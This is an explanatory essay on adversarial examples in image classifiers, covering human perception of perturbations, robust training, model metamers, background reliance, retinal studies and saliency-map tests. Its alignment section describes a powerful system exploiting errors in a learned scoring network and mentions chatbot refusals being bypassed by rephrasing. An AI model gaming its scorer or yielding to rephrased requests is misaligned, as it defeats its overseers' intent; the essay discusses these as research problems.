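In all three experiments, people favoured the copy that the networks favoured. Averaged over the budgets, they chose it about 53–55% of the time in the first experiment and 55–57% in the other two, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The bias grew with the budget but was still detectable at 2/255, with a Cohen's d of 0.18 to 0.20. If people's scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.18 means that about 57% of people would score above 50%.

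At that smallest budget, people in the cat-or-truck type of experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time. A coin tossed 100 times comes up heads 52 times or more in about 38% of attempts, so detecting this bias takes thousands of answers, not 100 from one person. A network that was not used to make the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. These scores are what one would expect if people detected the signal in 4% of trials, the network detected it in 71%, and both guessed in the rest. Lapses of attention also pull people's scores towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

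None of these percentages measures how often a perturbation changed the label people gave an image. People who classified single altered images made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), written by two of the researchers, adds that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. If a picture of a stapler were altered by 2/255 to look like a laptop, practically everyone would still see a stapler, but slightly more than half of the answers would pick it as the more laptop-like of two staplers.

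The experiments therefore support a weak form of the claim that people use what a perturbation contains. The perturbation influences their judgement of what a picture resembles, but it doesn't determine what they recognise in it. The experiments also show that people can extract some information about the target label without being aware of it, which a detection test would miss.

### What people may be responding to

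For the three experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations that had to fool six networks at once and still work after the image was rotated, resized or shifted. Both requirements select against adversarial bugs. In an example from Elsayed and colleagues, a cat image altered towards "dog" looks markedly less like a dog when the perturbation is made against fewer networks. A more typical perturbation, made by ordinary PGD against one network, may influence people less, or not at all.

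Even a perturbation that influences people may affect them and the network through different parts of its pattern. For example, a perturbation that makes a network label an omelette "cat" could contain both a faint outline of an ear and a fine texture that predicts "cat" in photographs. The network might switch labels mainly because of the texture, while people respond only to the ear, which they already use to recognize cats. Goh's leakage experiment showed that small perturbations can carry some robust evidence, the kind an ear outline would provide.

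Another experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues suggests that people may be responding to edges in the perturbations. They altered the same photographs with either convolutional networks or vision transformers, using a perturbation budget of 16/255, and asked 396 people which copy looked more like the target. People chose the transformers' version about 60–63% of the time. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the copy with more edges in its perturbation, though the correlation was only 0.16.

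Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. The results fit that conclusion but don't show which patterns those are. Reznik and colleagues caution that an effect that carries over from networks to people can come from a partial match between them, and doesn't show that they have the same category boundaries. To find out whether people respond to the fragile patterns themselves, researchers would have to remove any trace of ordinary outlines and parts from the perturbations and repeat the two-copy test.

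This means that people's unchanged answer about the stapler is poor evidence that they can't perceive the cue that changed the network's answer. The experiments are consistent with people perceiving at least part of the same faint pattern but giving it almost no weight, while the network gives it more weight than the visible stapler.

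## Whether robust training makes classifiers see as people do

Adversarial training penalises a network whenever a perturbation within the budget changes its answer, so the network gives less weight to faint patterns. If reliance on those patterns were the only difference between networks and people, a robust network would use the same cues as people. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argued similarly that because people ignore small perturbations, a network trained to ignore them should be closer to human vision. It supported this with a mathematical example and pictures of what robust networks respond to.

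### Accuracy against robustness

In the example, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong cue and d weak ones. The strong cue equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak cue is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak cue points to the right label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every cue by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same attack hardly affects the strong cue, whose values are 1 and −1, so a classifier that uses only that cue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

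No classifier can beat both of these at once. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier gets a share δ of unaltered inputs wrong, its accuracy under this attack is at most

p / (1 − p) × δ,

where p is the reliability of the strong cue. For p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has at most 76%.

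The bound follows from what the attacked inputs look like. On 5% of unaltered inputs, the strong cue is wrong and contradicts the weak ones. A classifier with a 1% error rate can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must usually side with the weak cues. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look exactly like these, but their strong cue is right. The classifier still usually sides with the weak cues, so it gets at least four-fifths of these inputs wrong. More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the task.

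This may be why adversarial training usually makes classifiers somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. But the example assumes that no robust cue is more than 95% reliable, and real photographs may contain better ones that current training doesn't find. The example also doesn't specify the strong cue, which could be the outline of the stapler or the colour of the desk.

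### Gradients that follow edges

Tsipras and colleagues also looked at gradients, which show how each pixel value affects a network's loss. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained ones followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers did no processing beyond rescaling the values and clipping the extremes.

They then ran PGD with much larger perturbation limits than they had used in training. On Restricted ImageNet, the Euclidean limit was 1 in training and 40 in the attack. Images altered to attack an ordinary network still looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those altered to attack a robust network often looked like members of another class.

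These results were pictures for readers to judge, and Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient experiments exploratory. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims about human-like robust models still rested mostly on visualisations. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) made the comparison more precise by measuring how closely a network's gradients resemble an independent estimate of the changes that would make an image more typical of the data. The resemblance, scored with an automatic measure of visual similarity rather than by people, grew with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined.

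### Perturbations that change what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) perturbed photographs using several ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, then asked 119 people to sort the results into the nine animal groups of Restricted ImageNet. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no burst of static afterwards, and people had unlimited time to answer.

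Most of the results are for perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 30. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, a length of 30 changes each value by about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale, slightly more than the largest change allowed in Veerabadran and colleagues' two-copy tests. People can still recognise the object under random noise of that length, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

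Perturbations made with a network adversarially trained on perturbations up to a length of 3 had the strongest effect on people. When they were designed only to make this network misclassify the image, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category at a length of 30. When they were designed to make the network choose a particular category, people picked that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations made with an ordinary network had little effect on people and didn't steer them towards the target at all. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, up to the same length, didn't work either.

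The effect was about the same for any exposure from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain it. It also didn't depend on starting the search from the animal photographs the network had trained on. People picked the target 55% of the time when the search started from arbitrary pictures collected online, and 70% when it started from random noise.

People no longer report the original category for these pictures, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They show that some of what a robust network treats as strong evidence for "dog" is also evidence for a dog to people. Ordinary networks had shown only a faint trace of this overlap. But the network and the people didn't weigh the evidence equally. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations had to be about twice as long to change people's answers as often as they changed those of a separately trained copy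 of the network. At intermediate lengths, the copy must therefore relabel many pictures that people do not.

### Images that look the same only to the network

These tests all begin with changes that the network responds to, but a network can also differ from people by failing to respond to changes they find obvious. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for such changes. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same output at a chosen stage of a network.

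To make a metamer, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted it over 24,000 gradient steps until the chosen stage's output matched its output for a photograph, such as one of an elephant. Later stages receive only that output, so they treat the two images alike. The researchers kept a metamer only if the match was much closer than for random pairs of training images and the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

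People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. Feather and colleagues first tested ten networks without adversarial training. People's accuracy fell from stage to stage and was close to guessing for the last stages, where many of the metamers look like static. The networks still recognised the metamers as easily as the photographs.

The metamers of all five adversarially trained networks in the next experiments were easier for people to recognise. Training on random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect, and neither did training on repainted ImageNet images, which makes a network rely more on shape. For every network tested, though, late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. The test also favours the networks, because people can beat chance among 16 categories even when a picture is badly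 distorted.

Among adversarially trained networks, greater robustness didn't reliably make the metamers more recognisable. Across 25 of these networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which could be due to chance (P = 0.099). Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet, and people recognised the metamers of one much more easily than those of the other.

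If a perfectly robust network labels a photograph "stapler", it gives the same label to every image that people can't tell apart from that photograph. But it may also label many images of static "stapler". Adversarial training penalises a network for reacting to changes that people ignore, but it doesn't directly penalise the network for ignoring changes that people notice, such as the disappearance of the stapler.

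Other networks also struggled to recognise an ordinary network's late-stage metamers, but found those of adversarially trained networks easier. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch with people comes from quirks of individual networks, and that adversarial training removes some of them. The search method also affects how recognisable the images are. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients for images that an ordinary network's late stages treat alike, and other networks recognised these far more accurately than metamers. This comparison used networks as judges, so it doesn't show how people would have done, but metamers may make the images a network treats alike look stranger than they typically are.

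### Why robust networks may rely more on backgrounds

Even a cue that people see clearly can be the wrong one. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on backgrounds. Their explanation starts with a weighted sum of cues and an attacker whose changes have a total Euclidean length of at most ε. The furthest the attacker can move the sum is

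ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

Suppose a classifier uses only the outline of a stapler, with a weight of 1. An attacker can then move the weighted sum by up to ε. Now suppose the classifier also uses three background cues that usually have the same value as the outline, and gives each of the four cues a weight of 1/4. The sum is the same for a typical photograph, but the attacker has to spread the same total change over four cues. The square root of the sum of the squared weights falls from 1 to 1/2, so the attacker can move the weighted sum by only ε/2. Background cues are less reliable, so the classifier loses some accuracy on ordinary images, but it does better under attack if ε is large enough.

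If the limit applies to each value separately, the attacker can move the sum by ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). This is ε in both cases, so adding background cues does not help unless they vary on a larger scale than the outline. If a cue's values are three times as large as the outline's, a classifier that relies on it needs a weight of only 1/3, and the attacker can move the sum by only ε/3. The difference in colour between grass and sand could be such a cue.

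Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained with Euclidean limits and half with per-value limits. One test used ImageNet-9, which places objects on backgrounds from other images. When the new backgrounds came from random images and no longer matched the object's class, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and one trained with a Euclidean limit of 5 lost 18.9%. Measured in percentage points, nine of the ten networks with Euclidean limits and five of the ten with per-value limits lost more than their ordinary counterparts. On Waterbirds, where water birds can appear on land and land birds on water, all ten networks with Euclidean limits and six of the ten with per-value limits lost more.

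Results on ObjectNet's household photographs support the same conclusion. The robust networks lost more accuracy there than their lower ImageNet scores would predict. This didn't happen on ImageNet-C, where noise and blur affect the object and background alike. The ObjectNet results are weaker evidence about backgrounds, because ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles.

A shortcut can even make a network more robust. The researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that the tint helped predict the label, then trained networks on them with ordinary training. When the test images were tinted the same way, networks trained with a more predictive tint were more accurate under attack. The tint raised one colour channel by a quarter of the brightness range, which a small perturbation can't undo.

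The theory assumes that cues from the object and the background occupy separate parts of the input. It doesn't explain why some networks trained with per-value limits relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did, but the experiments with Euclidean limits agree well with the theory. A network can resist small perturbations and still depend on a shortcut, and adversarial training can increase that dependence.

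### Images that divide robust classifiers

Reznik and colleagues compared people with robust classifiers on images designed to make the classifiers disagree. They used their four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of labels, such as "lion" and "race car", an evolutionary search looked for an image x that minimised

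−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x).

Here f(A | x) is one classifier's confidence in label A, and g(B | x) is the other's confidence in a different label, B. The sum approaches zero only if the first classifier is almost certain of A and the second is almost certain of B.

The search could adjust only the inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates ImageNet-like pictures, and not the pixels directly, so the results contained object-like forms rather than static. It produced three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ways to assign two of eight labels to a pair, for a total of 1,008 images.

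Sixty people judged 168 images each, with no time limit, and every image received ten judgements. People chose between the two labels and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often various predictions matched an individual person's choice.

| Source of the prediction | Match with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images made to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
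| The same four, on images made for other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7–73.2% (average 67.3%) |
| One other person | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the nine other people who saw the image | 85.0–86.8% |

ResNet-101 scored 51.3% on the images that targeted it, ConvNeXt-L 50.8%, Swin-L 49.3% and ViT-B/16 48.6%. None of these scores differs significantly from guessing. Ambiguous pictures don't explain this, because the four classifiers scored only 45.3–54.5% even when all ten people agreed. When people were certain, the classifiers matched 48.0–52.6% of their answers, while the majority of other people matched 92.6–93.5%. On a second measure, which took degrees of confidence into account, the two convolutional networks had a weak positive relationship with people's answers and the other two classifiers had no significant one.

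Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the images. The two classifiers each image targeted always gave opposite answers, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. The average across the four classifiers therefore had to be 50%, but individual classifiers could have scored higher or lower. If one classifier had divided the categories where people do, people would have agreed with it over each of the other three. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, with a realistic amount of disagreement. That classifier matched 85.5–87.9% of the simulated choices on the images that targeted it.

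The near-50% scores therefore show that none of the four is much more human-like than the rest. They don't show how far the four are from people in general, since two equally good classifiers would also split the human answers on images selected for their disagreement. The 17 other classifiers are a better guide to that distance, because the researchers didn't use them to make or select the images. They averaged 67.3%, which was much better than chance but 14 points below the agreement between two people. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the search looked for images that divide similar classifiers.

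More robust models were not better aligned with people. Across the 17 classifiers, the correlations of human agreement with robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy and network size ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With so few classifiers, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a modest link.

Reznik and colleagues point out that they tested only one kind of budget, 4/255 per value. They also used ready-made classifiers that differ in several ways, and only one trained copy of each, so they can't attribute a difference to a particular design. The images came from only one generator and eight labels. No one can run such a search against a person, so they can't rule out that individual people have similar blind spots.

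### How both sets of results can be true

Changing each colour value by up to 4/255 moves a 224-by-224 image a Euclidean distance of at most 6.1, less than a twentieth of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Adversarial training stabilises the label when the values in a training photograph change by this little, but it does not directly determine where the classifier should separate categories farther away. Reznik and colleagues use this to reconcile their results with the earlier ones. A robust classifier can ignore small changes to photographs, as people do, and still label other images differently from them.

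This can't be the whole explanation, because Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers with perturbations ten times as large as the training limit, and some of their searches started from noise. Some of what a network learns near photographs evidently also applies to images further away. But those searches pushed each image strongly towards one category, and people could see the evidence for that category too. Reznik and colleagues looked for images on which two classifiers disagree, where the answer depends more on how each classifier weighs the evidence. The twofold gap between people and networks in Gaziv and colleagues' results also shows that the two weigh evidence differently.

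The type of limit used in training may also matter. Gaziv and colleagues mainly used Euclidean limits and found that networks trained with per-value limits were significantly worse at steering people's answers. Reznik and colleagues tested only classifiers trained with per-value limits, so networks trained with Euclidean limits might agree with people more often. But Euclidean limits also increased reliance on backgrounds the most in Moayeri and colleagues' tests. These findings are compatible, because people can see the water behind a bird without using it to decide what kind of bird it is.

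Feather and colleagues and Reznik and colleagues both suggest trying generative classifiers, which learn what images of each category look like as well as how to tell the categories apart. That knowledge might help guide how they classify images very unlike the training photographs. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, generative classifiers predicted human judgements better than the purely discriminative ones tested, but it is still unknown whether they would draw more human-like boundaries between ImageNet's categories.

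## From a flipped label to a case for checking a model's features

A classifier can have high accuracy, and even high robust accuracy, and still rely on cues that people ignore. Flipped labels like the stapler's therefore often appear in an argument for examining what classifiers rely on. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. A change to an image flips the label, but people still see the same content. This is true of nearly all small perturbations, though people can often spot them and their judgements shift very slightly towards the new label.
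2. The decision therefore depends on something that people don't treat as content. It does, but that something may be a quirk of one network's weights that predicts nothing in ordinary photographs.
3. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal this. It could hardly have done so, because test images come from the same source as training images and nobody has altered them to cause mistakes.
4. A classifier that depends on such things can fail when conditions change or when someone searches for a failure.
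5. Developers should therefore check which features a classifier uses, as well as how accurate it is.

### What a check adds to accuracy

The best evidence that unintended cues fail in new conditions comes from unperturbed images, such as cows on beaches and X-rays from new hospitals. The flipped label is itself a failure, found by searching, but it is weaker evidence about new conditions because some fragile patterns still work in newly collected photographs.

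A developer can measure accuracy in new conditions without knowing which features the model uses, but only in conditions they have thought of and can get images from. For example, moving the stars and moons would not expose a network that counts white pixels. But a developer who knows that a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's metal token can expect trouble at any hospital with a different token before anyone collects an X-ray there.

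Checking a model's features won't catch adversarial bugs, because they aren't cues the network learned from its data. Only a search for failures would find them. The check may also not be worth the effort. Someone who sorts holiday photographs from one camera, and can fix mistakes with a click, may reasonably check only the model's accuracy.

A check also produces only a description, such as "this network uses the fine texture of the background". Someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable, usually by asking whether a person would use the same cue. That standard seems obviously right for recognizing staplers, but less so for tasks that people do badly.

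### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Ophthalmologists routinely photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict each person's sex from 173,819 such photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study. On later photographs from the same study, it was right 86.5% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.93, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen pair of photographs, one from each sex, in the right order 93% of the time. An earlier network, trained on about ten times as many photographs, reached an AUROC of 0.97.

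In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance, or than 31 non-experts, at telling a person's sex from a retinal photograph. Korot and colleagues' network was right 77.0% of the time even on 714 photographs that the researchers had set aside as too poor to grade. In the one test photograph where a person's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, the network's answer matched the genetic sex, so it was counted as an error.

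Limiting a model to the cues people already use would discard this information, and there is little reason to do so here, because nobody determines a person's sex by looking at their retina. The example supports only part of the case against such a limit. It shows that a cue unknown to people can be real, but Korot and colleagues did not test whether small perturbations could reverse the network's answers, so it does not show that the faint patterns in adversarial examples are real.

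### Real patterns, noise and artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks why anyone should trust the cues humans use. The question goes back to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", yet everyone expects emeralds to stay green. The stars and moons posed the same problem, since location and shape fitted all the training pictures equally well. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of thought.

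Another philosopher, W. V. Quine, answered that evolution had shaped which similarities people notice, because noticing them helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives people some reason to trust their own cues but no reason to reject others. Quine himself expected mature sciences to outgrow the everyday sense of similarity. Human ancestors never needed to predict how proteins fold, so evolution is unlikely to have given people the right cues for that. Some other animals have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that are invisible to most people.

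Researchers had mostly treated the patterns in adversarial examples as either random noise or real structure in the data. Buckner does not conclude that the patterns are real properties of objects, and he adds a third possibility, that some are artefacts, meaning systematic patterns that arise when an instrument or a method of analysis interacts with the world. For example, a lens flare reliably indicates where the light source is, but the streak is not in the scene itself.

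Artefacts can also arise in human vision. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where sunlight flickering between the trees set off a visual migraine aura, a jagged shimmering pattern. The aura perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but removing it with medicine would not have changed the trees. Buckner draws from this a test for artefacts in science. If researchers change a pattern and the thing they are studying stays the same, the pattern probably isn't part of it.

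An artefact can help with one task and mislead in another. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and +1, the sum is

(4/π) · (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …).

The sum overshoots beside every jump, which is called the Gibbs phenomenon. With 5 waves, it peaks at 1.182 instead of 1. With 125 waves, it still peaks at 1.179, though 25 times closer to the jump. The peak is a good guide to where the jump is, but it is about 18% higher than the signal's value. In Buckner's example, the overshoot might help someone measure the timing of heartbeats, but someone who used it to gauge the heart's voltage and calibrate a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

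Buckner suspects that the later layers of neural networks contain artefacts of this sort. If so, discarding every non-robust feature would waste information, and using them without understanding where they came from would be dangerous. Buckner proposes that researchers sort these features into kinds and find out which network designs and training choices produce each one. Researchers could discard some immediately, such as Goh's contaminated features, because the useful part predicts the label at least as well without the fragile part.

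Buckner also proposes triangulation, which means training many different kinds of network on the same data and trusting patterns more when all of them find them. Li and colleagues' comparison of learning methods was a rough test of this kind, and non-robust features did poorly in it, though the design put them at a disadvantage. The same training data can also give separate networks the same weakness, as in Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, so agreement between networks isn't proof. Buckner acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which design choices they need to vary.

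Buckner also doubts whether most adversarial images have a correct label, since they were made purely to get different answers from people and networks. That is a fair point about Nguyen and colleagues' patterns, which show no object. It is less convincing for a perturbed photograph of a stapler, because the original photograph was of a real stapler.

### Cues that people can vouch for

The strongest reason to use a human standard is that people often define the task. People invented the category "stapler", and a stapler classifier is useful only if it applies the word where they would. A faint pattern that usually accompanies staplers can help it do that, but if the pattern conflicts with the visible object, the object determines the correct label. For the retinal photographs, the correct answer comes from a person's records or genes, not from what people see in the image.

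Even there, someone has to foresee when the network will fail, which is hard without knowing what it relies on. Korot and colleagues also tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, taken with a different camera and from patients with more eye disease. Accuracy fell to 78.6%. It was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea (the centre of the retina, which provides the sharpest vision) and 69.4% for eyes with a diseased one. Always answering "female" would have scored about 54%. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of only 0.80 for a varied group of clinic patients, though with a different network and different data.

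Korot and colleagues discovered that their network was less accurate on diseased eyes by dividing up the results afterwards. They suggest that the fovea is important to the network, and anyone who had known this beforehand could have predicted the drop. Finding out afterwards did no harm, because nobody needs a network to determine a patient's sex. But if a network diagnosed a disease from a cue that nobody could identify, its mistakes might harm patients before anyone noticed the pattern.

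An unknown cue may also reflect another difference between the groups. If the men in a collection were older than the women, for instance, a network could use signs of age. In a later study of diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and long-term blood sugar. Their better network still reached an AUROC of 0.75. Matching makes those four explanations unlikely, but it can't rule out a difference that nobody has thought of. Buckner defends non-human cues but accepts that people "cannot certify their provenance" with their own senses and judgement.

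However, people can sometimes learn to inspect a cue. Delavari and colleagues' earlier study produced nine hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a summary of that work, reports that five held up on new photographs. For example, male eyes had a darker area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and longer blood vessels with more branches. The 26 ophthalmologists performed much better after learning to look for the new features (Cohen's d = 2.63).

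Their improvement doesn't prove that the network relies on the same features, and the differences people have named may be only part of what networks use. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, measurements such as the paths of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc gave an AUROC of 0.78 in young adults. That is well below the 0.93 for Korot and colleagues' network, though the two studies examined very different groups of people.

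The retinal studies suggest that developers should judge a cue by whether people can learn to see or measure it, find out when it fails, and decide whether it suits the task, rather than by whether people would have used it on their own. Familiar cues can fail this standard. Anyone can see the grass behind a cow, for example, but it is the wrong basis for the label "cow". A cue that nobody can describe may still be worth using when someone can check each answer independently, as a laboratory can check a predicted protein structure.

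### A small version of the alignment problem

Some AI safety researchers treat adversarial examples as a small version of the alignment problem, the problem of making a system do what people intend. Communications of the ACM quotes Ilyas as saying that useful but easily reversed features reveal "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models". Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for alignment.

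Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, explains why such failures could matter even without an attacker. Suppose a network has learned to score how good an action looks, and is right about nearly every action that people ordinarily take. A more powerful system then uses those scores to choose from an enormous number of possible actions. Because it searches for the highest score, it may find, as an attacker would, a strange action that the network has wrongly scored as excellent.

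Davis describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that shows how a test can miss such errors. A network learned to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, it classified 10 million more without a mistake. Yet its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so it misclassified some points on the spheres. Finding no errors in 10 million random points is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 in 10 million (at 95% confidence), and a targeted search can find errors that random testing would almost never find.

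In 2018, two alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagreed about whether better training can remove such errors. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the usual training method, to keep producing "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find. He thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity and data to classify every perturbed image correctly than to classify most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

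Davis tentatively saw support for Christiano's view in Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations made with robust networks also change what people see. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, has also risen, from 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network in 2017 to 71% for a 2023 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined. These results don't settle the dispute, since larger networks and more data have helped but haven't solved even this limited problem.

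Nicholas Carlini, whose attacks helped defeat defensive distillation, was more pessimistic when he spoke to alignment researchers (quoted in Willison, 2024). He noted that a chatbot may refuse a dangerous question but answer when someone asks it another way. Researchers on adversarial examples had a much simpler goal, to keep an image's original label, and had written over 9,000 papers in ten years with "very very very limited progress on this one small problem". Carlini told the audience that their problem was harder and that they might have less time to solve it. "Very limited" may be too harsh given the rise to 71%, but that figure covers only one small image collection and one kind of budget.

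The analogy is weakest where it relies on a limit to the size of the perturbation. Within that limit, adversarial training can reuse each image's original label without a person relabelling it. A reader commenting on Davis's essay points out that a system choosing actions has no comparable limit. People would have to judge new cases, which is slow and expensive, and their judgements may have weaknesses that a search could exploit. Salvatore and colleagues also warn that alignment may be harder, because it requires good behaviour across an exponentially large range of text and images.

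Another reader doubts that every important category has a boundary a robust classifier could learn. For example, a tiny change to a business plan might decide whether the business makes a profit. Someone else replies that a boundary can be learnable without being smooth, and that the danger is that the learned boundary is wrong in places ordinary examples don't reveal.

Image classifiers may also be a poor guide to systems that can reconsider their answers. A typical classifier processes an image once and must choose a label, while other systems might re-examine the evidence, ask a person or decline to act. These precautions would help only if the system detected a possible error, and classifiers often mislabel adversarial examples with high confidence.

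## How to test which features a model uses

A developer may suspect that a classifier recognises staplers by the desk underneath them. To check, the developer can make a heat map of the pixels that influence the score, edit the photograph and see whether the answer changes, compare the classifier's mistakes with people's, or switch off parts of the network. Many developers start with the heat map because it needs only the classifier and one photograph.

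### Heat maps of influential pixels

In a weighted sum, a pixel value x with weight w adds w · x to the score, so a program can colour every pixel by its contribution. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, and heat-map methods differ in what they use instead. The simplest uses the gradient of the label's score. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the label's score and divides it among the units in the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose shares R add up to the score:

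R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x).

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small edge patterns from across the image and computes a weighted sum of the results. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision here measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with a horse above those without one.

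For one horse photograph, the deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost ten years. When the researchers edited the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified the photograph as "horse", but the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car "horse".

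Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar ones. It sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups. One focused on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other surroundings, and two on the tag, with one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. Grouping the maps also revealed a shortcut in the deep network. The researchers had made photographs square by repeating the pixels at their borders, which gave many aeroplane pictures plain blue strips, and the network used these strips as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected its output. People had already looked through the maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this.

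### Maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map can look convincing but reveal little about the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random values, one block of layers at a time starting from the output, and redrew the maps after each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change. Gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same map throughout, as did guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM.

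In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Someone looking at the map could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no training or classifier. A map that traces the outline of a stapler may therefore show only that the photograph contains a stapler-shaped outline.

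Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks, but the pattern of which pixels counted for the label and which against it disappeared almost at once. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps of a VGG-16 network also kept the outline of a bird. An LRP map alone would therefore have been weak evidence that a classifier relied on the source tag, and the edited photographs made the case much stronger.

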